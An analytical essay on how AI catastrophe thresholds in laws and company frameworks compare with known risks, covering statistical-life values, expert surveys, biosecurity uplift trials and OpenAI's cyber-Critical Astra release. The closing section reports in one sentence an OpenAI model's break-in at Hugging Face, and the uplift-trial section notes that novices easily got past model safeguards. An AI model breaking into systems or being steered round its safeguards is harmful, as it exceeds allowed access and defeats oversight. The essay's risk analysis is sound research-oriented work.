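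Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, combined severity with likelihood by looking for threats with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. He gave no percentages, but if "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion either way. These tests reflect the principle that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful AI. That principle seems right to me, but applying it requires probabilities that nobody can estimate well, and Karnofsky describes his own damage estimates as rough. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

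### The value of a death in each threshold

Dividing the dollar figure in a threshold by its number of people gives an implied exchange rate. For SB 53, $1 billion divided by 50 is $20 million per person. OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are vague, but the lowest natural reading of each, 2,000 people and $200 billion, gives $100 million per person. Other readings give very different rates, such as about $22 million (9,000 deaths and $200 billion) or $450 million (2,000 deaths and $900 billion).

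American agencies have an official figure to compare these with, the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it largely from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses that value for analyses with a base year of 2025.

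At this value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million, so California's two figures are fairly close. OpenAI's are further apart, because 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $28.4 billion. A purely financial disaster therefore has to be about seven times as bad as a deadly one to reach the $200 billion threshold.

Reaching either of OpenAI's figures is enough, so the two together don't imply that OpenAI values a life at $100 million. Dividing one figure by the other would show how the drafters valued lives only if they had chosen the two harms to be equally bad, and there is little sign that they did. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later halved the number of people and kept the money figure. This doubled the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million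 per person, though the legislators probably didn't think that a life had become twice as valuable.

Separate thresholds for deaths and property damage can also rank disasters in the wrong order. Under California's thresholds, an incident that kills 51 people and destroys no property counts as a catastrophe, but one that kills 49 people and destroys $999 million of property does not. At the official value of a life, the first costs $724 million and the second about $1.7 billion.

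Lawmakers could avoid this by adding the two kinds of harm. With *D* for the number of people killed or seriously injured and *L* for the property loss in dollars, a rule with the same end points would be:

*D* / 50 + *L* / 1 billion > 1

Under this rule, 40 deaths and a $300 million loss would score 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and count. But the rule really would put a price of $20 million on a death, and lawmakers would have to defend that figure. They would also have to say whether a serious injury is as bad as a death, which the current wording lets them avoid.

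Official values of life are open to dispute. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had planned to value a child's life at twice an adult's. Kip Viscusi, a leading economist in the field, told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. The agency withdrew the guidance (Federal Register, 2026).

### NotPetya and COVID-19 as yardsticks

People who discuss AI catastrophes often have NotPetya and COVID-19 in mind. NotPetya, a cyberattack that spread through companies around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars in lost output. Karnofsky uses both to show what damage is plausible. The table compares them with each threshold.

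| Threshold | People | Money | NotPetya | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | 20 times the money line | Above |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and OpenAI's compliance document | More than 50 | $1 billion | 10 times the money line | Above |
| Karnofsky, substantial likelihood | None given | $10 billion | On the line | Above |
| Karnofsky, nontrivial likelihood | None given | $100 billion | A tenth of the line | Above |
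| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | A twentieth of the line, or less | Above |

COVID-19 exceeds every threshold, so a harm "as bad as COVID-19" is severe under any of these definitions, and only its likelihood remains to be judged. NotPetya is more useful for telling the thresholds apart, because it is a catastrophe by the legal figures but not a "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. A company could truthfully say that its model might enable another NotPetya and that it poses no risk of "severe harm" as OpenAI defines it.

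Whether a harm meets the legal definition also depends on how it happens and what kind of loss it causes. California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used a model to write the next NotPetya and then ran the attack themselves, even $10 billion in damage might fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have covered models that instruct people in attacking critical infrastructure. Among economic losses, SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property. COVID-19's economic cost was mostly lost output, so a similar pandemic would qualify because of its deaths.

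Both yardsticks are also extreme cases, which is why people remember them. Karnofsky notes that in many years no cyberattack does damage on NotPetya's scale, and that such damage generally appears to be declining. NotPetya therefore shows how bad an attack can be but is a poor guide to the average attack.

### OpenAI's five tests

Severity is one of five tests that OpenAI applies to dangerous capabilities. A capability that passes all five becomes a Tracked Category, with regular testing and capability thresholds. In April 2025 there were three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

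The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm. This excludes a general feeling that very capable models are dangerous. It also excludes real dangers whose causal path nobody has worked out yet, which is a serious limitation for a technology with so little history.

For OpenAI to track a risk, it must be *measurable*, meaning that tests of the capability closely follow the potential for harm. This requirement excludes some risks because of the state of testing, regardless of their size. For example, OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It lists nuclear risk as a Research Category, a group of capabilities that it studies but doesn't yet track. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, is in the same group because threat models for it are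 immature.

The harm must be *severe*, which requires at least thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single attack like NotPetya would not qualify. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many smaller harms.

The harm must be *net new*, meaning that people could not cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI. For example, a model adds something new if it lets an amateur make a certain poison, but not if it only helps a well-funded laboratory that could already make the poison produce the same amount for the same money. Fixing the baseline at 2021 also prevents the excuse that Koessler and colleagues worried about, in which each model looks harmless because an earlier one could do nearly as much. However, a 2021 baseline gets less realistic every year, and it doesn't measure how much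 risk a release would add to a world where defences have improved or similar models are free to download.

Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or that nothing feasible can prevent it once the outcome has occurred. This excludes harms that build up slowly enough for society to respond. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example. If criminals started using AI for fraud on a large scale, banks might invest in better detection after the first incidents and stop most of the potential damage.

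A capability has to pass every test to be on the list, so failing one is enough to exclude it. Persuasion is in neither the tracked nor the research group. Whether OpenAI considers an untracked risk harmless depends on which test it failed, because a risk can fail "measurable" and still be severe.

### Harms that deaths and dollars leave out

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop, favours numerical estimates where possible, but says that damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on seems "inherently qualitative". For such harms, it suggests agreeing on a set of bad scenarios in advance. The full scenario would be the top tier, and partial versions would be lower tiers. A group worried about elections might, for example, put a fake story that misleads one town in a low tier and a national result that most voters reject in the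 top one. This method can rank election harms against each other, but it can't be used to determine which tier is as bad as a thousand deaths. The memo describes who sets acceptable levels as a political question that governments have so far left to AI companies.

Some attacks do almost all their damage in ways that can't be counted in deaths or repair bills. Hackers once stole American government employees' personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Karnofsky thinks the most important effect was arguably on American covert operations in China, and he doesn't know how anyone would put a price on it. He has the same difficulty with election manipulation, but he still includes persuasion in his list of threats because the harm seems "at least plausibly sufficient". SB 1047's "comparable severity" clause called for much the same judgement, the quality of which depends on the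 person making it.

Harms also differ in whether they can be reversed. A factory fire and a permanent loss of political freedom might cost the same in the first year, but owners can rebuild the factory. The death and dollar figures don't distinguish the two, although OpenAI's fifth test partly does. Irreversibility also affects how much evidence a regulator should demand before acting, because waiting for a first incident is reasonable only if society can recover from it.

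The American laws and OpenAI's compliance document count harm from a single incident, so they can miss harm that accumulates slowly. Suppose a model helps fraudsters take $2,000 from each of a million people in separate scams. The total loss is $2 billion, twice California's figure, but each scam is a separate incident far below it. A faulty medical chatbot linked to 40 deaths a month would be linked to 480 in a year without any one incident exceeding 50. The rule is practical because investigators can usually say when an incident happened and what caused it, and regulators have other laws for fraud and faulty products. Still, a report of "no catastrophic risk" is compatible with very large harm.

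**Dread and involuntariness.** People judge risks by more than the number of deaths. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities, and concluded that the public accepts risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues later asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two factors accounted for most of the variation. "Dread" covered lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covered hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

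In one of these studies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose rankings mostly matched expected deaths, put it twentieth. Slovic argued that the public's broader idea of risk includes legitimate concerns, such as whether the people exposed to a danger had agreed to it or would benefit from it. Slovic and colleagues also found that familiarity, control and fairness mattered in addition to whether a risk was voluntary.

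A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly affect people who never chose to take the risk. Skiing and driving are therefore poor reference cases for an acceptable level of AI risk, even if the numbers match. The $14.2 million value of a life has the same problem, since it is based largely on workers who accepted a risk in return for pay. I would not multiply deaths by a "dread factor", because its size would be arbitrary and vivid dangers would outrank dull ones that kill more people. It is clearer to give the expected deaths and then say separately who bears the risk and whether they had a choice.

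### Asking experts to rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to include the missing harms in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ran three rounds of a Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The 272 participants judged 24 risks. Each participant rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

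For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a political outcome such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

If organisations carried on as usual, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

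These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 a death, compared with $20 million in SB 53 and roughly $100 million in OpenAI's framework. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so it would count as catastrophic on this scale, as would a threat to humanity's existence. An expert who gave a risk a 12% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of either. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That is hard to accept for the financial definition, because societies live with a substantial chance of another $100 billion hurricane.

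The researchers originally set the money line at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belongs to no level. They also acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A forecasting tournament that they cite used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths, and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The different definitions could explain much of the gap between those figures and 21%. Some of the gap may also exist because specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good track records.

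Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which treats every step as equally large. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people, which is level 3. Another has a 50% chance of doing nothing (level 1) and a 50% chance of killing a million people (level 5). Its average is also 3, although its expected death toll is 10,000 times higher. The top five risks in the study had averages between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when the researchers asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns.

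Adding up the probabilities is also wrong. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all had the same underlying cause, it could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined chance and warn readers not to infer it. The study is best used as evidence of what a fairly worried group of specialists believes, and of which risks they think ordinary precautions would reduce. It is much weaker evidence of how often catastrophes will happen.

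### Combining four risks in one grade

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code tells companies to define measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, which tests AI models. A company's top tier for cyberattacks may involve more or less harm than its top tier for manipulation.

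A public dashboard nevertheless combines the four into one grade. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public tests by risk. They reworded the questions and set them in realistic workplace scenarios so that models could not simply rely on remembered answers. They scored 18 models' responses from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and converted the scores into grades from F− to A+.

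The published overall scores match a simple average of the four risks. Anthropic's models, for example, scored 85.7 on weapons, 73.3 on cyber offence, 75.4 on loss of control and 59.8 on manipulation, which average to the published 73.5. With equal weights, a ten-point improvement on manipulation cancels a ten-point decline on weapons. The tests can't show whether that trade-off is sensible, because they measure how a model responds to a request, not how many people would be hurt if it complied.

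The dashboard is most useful for showing how much a grade depends on such choices. Users can switch from a model's average response to its worst response to each question, which lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50. For a danger such as weapons advice, the worst case is probably the better guide, since an attacker can keep rewording a question until the model answers.

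Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. For a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the result is:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A well-behaved but powerful model might have *s* = 90 and *c* = 60, and a less careful, weaker one *s* = 60 and *c* = 20. If ability doesn't count (*w* = 0), the first model scores higher, by 90 to 60. At *w* = 0.5, the weaker model looks safer, by about 69 to 60. Both rankings are defensible, because the first describes how the models behave, and the second also allows for how much damage they could do if they misbehaved.

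Emmerson and colleagues checked some of their steps. A human reviewer agreed that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation, where small changes in wording matter more. Of 21 volunteers asked to explore the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

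## Biological weapons as the reference case

Developers have worked out the comparison with known risks most fully for biological weapons. By May 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published a safety framework with nearly the same threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all six belong, describes the shared test as whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with what they could do otherwise.

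### Why developers started with biology

Governments already keep lists of dangerous agents, so a developer doesn't have to prove that smallpox is dangerous. Natural pandemics also give a measure of potential damage. A Carnegie Endowment primer on AI safety commitments cites an estimate that the 1918 flu killed 2% of the world's population, and Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its yardstick. Deliberate attempts to build and use biological weapons are also on record. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites estimates that the Soviet weapons programme cost $35 billion and Iraq's $80 million, and that Rhodesia killed hundreds of African nationalists with chemical and biological weapons in the 1970s.

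Biological weapons also require expertise that a language model might supply. Few people have that expertise, and very few of those want to make such a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the worry that a capable model could act as an expert adviser to anyone who asked, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make one. Money alone has not been enough. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction by Righetti's figures, but its biological attacks failed. Developers can measure whether novices do better with a model than without one, though not how many people want to start an epidemic.

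This record is weaker than it looks because the pandemics and the terrorist attacks in it are separate events. The pandemics show how bad an epidemic can be, but no terrorist caused them. We can learn something about motives and difficulty from the terrorist attacks, though none of them set off an epidemic. Someone who warns of "an AI-assisted COVID-19" is therefore combining the severity of the pandemics with a likelihood drawn from the attacks.

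### Anthropic's safety levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the microbes they handle. Level 1 requires little more than good hygiene, while staff at level 4 may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In September 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its first safety framework on this system. Its "AI Safety Levels" required stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's precautions in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

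The analogy with biosafety levels expresses a sensible rule, that a laboratory without level 4 containment doesn't do level 4 work, but it fits badly in other ways. A laboratory assigns a level to a microbe that has already infected people, whereas Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built. A microbe's properties are also fairly stable, but a model can become more capable when someone gives it a new tool or a better prompt. Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, while Anthropic's third level was mostly meant to stop deliberate misuse and theft.

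Anthropic has since dropped most of the system. In October 2024 it redefined the levels as sets of safeguards rather than classes of model. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and stopped specifying levels for future models. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, calls fixed lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid". Anthropic now wants developers to make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It still uses the name "ASL-3" for protections it already has in place.

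Anthropic has also dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It now recommends standards for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to meeting them alone, though it still promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. A company can adapt an argument, unlike a checklist, to a threat that nobody foresaw. But outsiders can more easily check that a company has installed a lock than that its argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is.

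Two biological and chemical thresholds remain. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, to develop a *novel* weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

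### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI also separates known weapons from new ones. A model reaches its High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance must add to what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

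OpenAI describes the resulting risk as more likely and more frequent terrorism "using known reference-class threats". The phrase treats severity as settled, because people already know roughly what the listed agents do. A High model would change how often someone uses them, which is difficult to observe because such attacks are so rare. Suppose a serious attack happens on average once every 30 years, and AI doubles the rate. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 72% to 51%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the models were safe.

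The High threshold also doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could be 0.01% of them or all of them. The difference matters a great deal when millions of people have the required background. Others have suggested figures. The Carnegie primer proposes a chance of success above 10% for a college-educated attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months. Righetti uses a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza.

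A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new "Class A" agent (the top category on the American public health agency's list). Or it can use connected equipment to carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention, so the threat need not be new. The second way is probably still some distance off, because NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* finds that laboratory robots are not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need a human operator. NTI is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

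OpenAI's general definition of Critical is a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* contrasts this with High, which covers existing routes to harm. The biological definition still relies on a precedent for severity, because nobody can say how bad an unknown agent would be without comparing it to a known one. The comparison is also loose, because the top category includes both smallpox, which spreads between people, and anthrax, which normally doesn't. OpenAI evidently has contagious agents in mind, since it warns of millions of deaths and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

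OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and has promised to halt development at the Critical level. In mid-2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that the company expected its coming models to reach High, and soon afterwards OpenAI began applying the High safeguards as a precaution.

### Why the baseline year is fixed

2021 was the last full year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A baseline of 2021 tools therefore includes search engines, textbooks and scientific papers but no modern chatbot, so comparing a new model with that baseline counts everything that chatbots have added since.

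Fixing the baseline year prevents what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost", in which each new model looks like a small addition. In a hypothetical case, 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task using 2021 tools, and three successive models raise this to 5%, 8% and 11%. A developer has decided that a rise of five percentage points calls for stronger safeguards.

| Compared with | First model | Second model | Third model |
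|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | +3 | **+6** | **+9** |
| The first model | – | +3 | **+6** |
| The model just before it | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The second model crosses the line if the baseline is 2021. If the baseline moves forward to the first model, the crossing comes one model later, and if it moves with every release, no model ever crosses. Anthropic's approach is similar to the middle row, because its threshold for novel weapons uses a world with the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Amazon and Meta compared their models with the resources available at the time of testing, which risks the outcome in the bottom row, where no model ever crosses.

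A fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, and it is also hard to test against. Researchers can block chatbots, but they can't give a control group the internet of 2021. If today's web explains laboratory work better than it did then, perhaps partly because AI helped write it, the control group will do better and the measured uplift will be smaller than it would be against the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition.

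### Two trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured uplift directly by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Both used models from around mid-2025, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran their study in a real laboratory for the research group Active Site. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested people on computer-based tasks.

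| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds |
| Control group | Internet with AI blocked | Internet without AI |
| Task | Eight weeks of practical work with harmless stand-ins | Written and computing problems, some taking up to 13 hours |
| Result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | AI users were 4.16 times as accurate |
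| 95% interval for the ratio of AI users to controls | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The laboratory result is much less certain than "no significant difference" suggests. Four of 77 people finished with AI and five of 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With the low rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed an effect that would worry a regulator.

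Partial progress is more informative. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants reached the stage with AI than without it. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For these models and users, AI therefore probably provides some benefit, but a very large one is unlikely.

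The desk study found a clear effect. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as useful as a virologist. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. Most participants also reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

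The results are compatible because Zhang's participants had to produce correct answers, while Hong's had to get physical procedures to work. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Heavy AI users did no better on the cell task than light users. A developer that relied only on written tests would have overestimated how much these models helped in a laboratory.

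Some important decisions relied on smaller studies. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this finding contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They note that earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

### Forecasts of the annual risk

Neither trial measured how much more likely an epidemic has become, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting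 test.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio.

Righetti estimated the narrower risk that one to five people, without a state or organisation behind them, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped by the chance that one of them tries in a given year and by the chance that the attack spreads. Where no precedent existed, he used frequencies from other fields.

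| Forecaster | Annual chance without the AI ability | With it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches top virologists on a written test |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | AI coaches novices in laboratory work and attack planning |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | Same as Righetti |

If the institute's figures stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would rise from 3% to 14%. Righetti estimates the increase at about 12,000 expected deaths a year. In his model, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because he assumes most of the newcomers are less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

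These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate for a world without the AI ability. The institute's median expert gave a 1.5% risk if AI passed the written test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, even though the second ability is more dangerous. The experts may have taken the test as a sign of much wider progress, or they may be unable to distinguish risks this small.

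The 1.5% figure was a forecast for 2028, and the experts gave it before the laboratory trial showed that good written answers don't translate directly into practical success. o3's passing the test therefore also doesn't mean that the risk is now 1.5%. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would master the written test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues report that experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group to finish the core tasks.

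The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers. This agreement doesn't make the estimates accurate. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Righetti is a senior author of the laboratory trial and the institute helped run his survey.

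The forecasts are more useful for comparing safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the institute's median expert thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and their safeguards hard to bypass, and sellers of synthetic DNA screened customers and orders. Even if all the probabilities are several times too high, that is a good reason to take both measures seriously.

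### From a laboratory exercise to an attack

The ideal test of a model would be to have novices try to build and release a real weapon, but nobody can run that test ethically. Researchers use proxies instead, which are easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others.

The laboratory trial was easier than an attack in some ways. Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or hide from the police. They also did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of them. Completing all three core tasks therefore doesn't show that someone could carry out a whole project.

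A real attacker could work for longer than the study's eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and might care more about succeeding than a student paid by the hour. An attacker in 2026 can also use far better models than the participants had. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

An older experiment had the same gap. From 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a nuclear bomb from public information. This was the Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The physicists could describe tests they wanted, and experts told them what the results would have been. After about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

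The physicists never built anything. Their work showed that secrecy about design was a weak defence, but a country that copied them would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium and an industry to process it. In today's terms, they passed a desk study, but no laboratory trial followed. Biology has no material as hard to obtain as plutonium, so a good written plan is probably a larger share of the work. Much can still go wrong after the planning, as Hong's participants showed. The physicists were also recent PhDs, so their success doesn't show what a novice could have done.

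### Does AI add anything to public information?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bioterrorism is as much an internet risk as an AI risk had good support when chatbots were new. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack, a finding the Carnegie primer cites. Information may also not be the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that better information alone may not get an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials, so it treats the novice threshold mainly as a trigger for closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

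The usual reply is that a novice may not be able to use information just because it is online. They may not know which of fifty papers matters or why an experiment failed, and an interactive adviser can tell them. The trials are a fair test of this reply because both groups had the internet. On written problems, people without AI did far worse than those with it, so the objection that the information is already public fails. The laboratory results do not refute that objection for mid-2025 models, but their margin of error is wide.

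More recent evidence concerns well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as having reached the first of its two thresholds, which covers known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Such groups can already read the literature and pay for equipment, but they lack rare specialists, so a model that could replace one would give them something that public information doesn't.

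That judgement depends on very few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, estimates that Anthropic's human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model inadequate, up to 63% of similar experts could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

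## Cyber offence and the claim of no precedent

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves that level for new routes to severe harm "with no ready precedent", and none of its earlier models had reached it in any category. Yet it should be fairly easy to compare a model that hacks with a known risk. Criminals and governments break into networks all the time, which has left a much longer record of harm than bioterrorism has, and researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone.

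### What the two cyber thresholds measure

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep hackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. At this level, OpenAI mainly expects more of the attacks that already happen, perhaps enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

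The Critical threshold concerns harder targets and less human help. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools, it finds and exploits zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

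Neither condition mentions precedent, and attacks of both kinds have happened before. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, exploited several zero-days and damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. A model could therefore reach Critical by doing something that a government's hackers did years ago. The novelty would be in who could do it. In describing the risk, OpenAI mentions catastrophe from "unilateral actors", and under its test a harm can be "net new" because of the scale, the cost or the type of attacker. On this reading, "no ready precedent" means that one person, or the model itself, could do what used to take a state.

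### Four weeks from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had not finished testing. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, prompted partly by Astra and partly by another OpenAI model's break-in at the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used.

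OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

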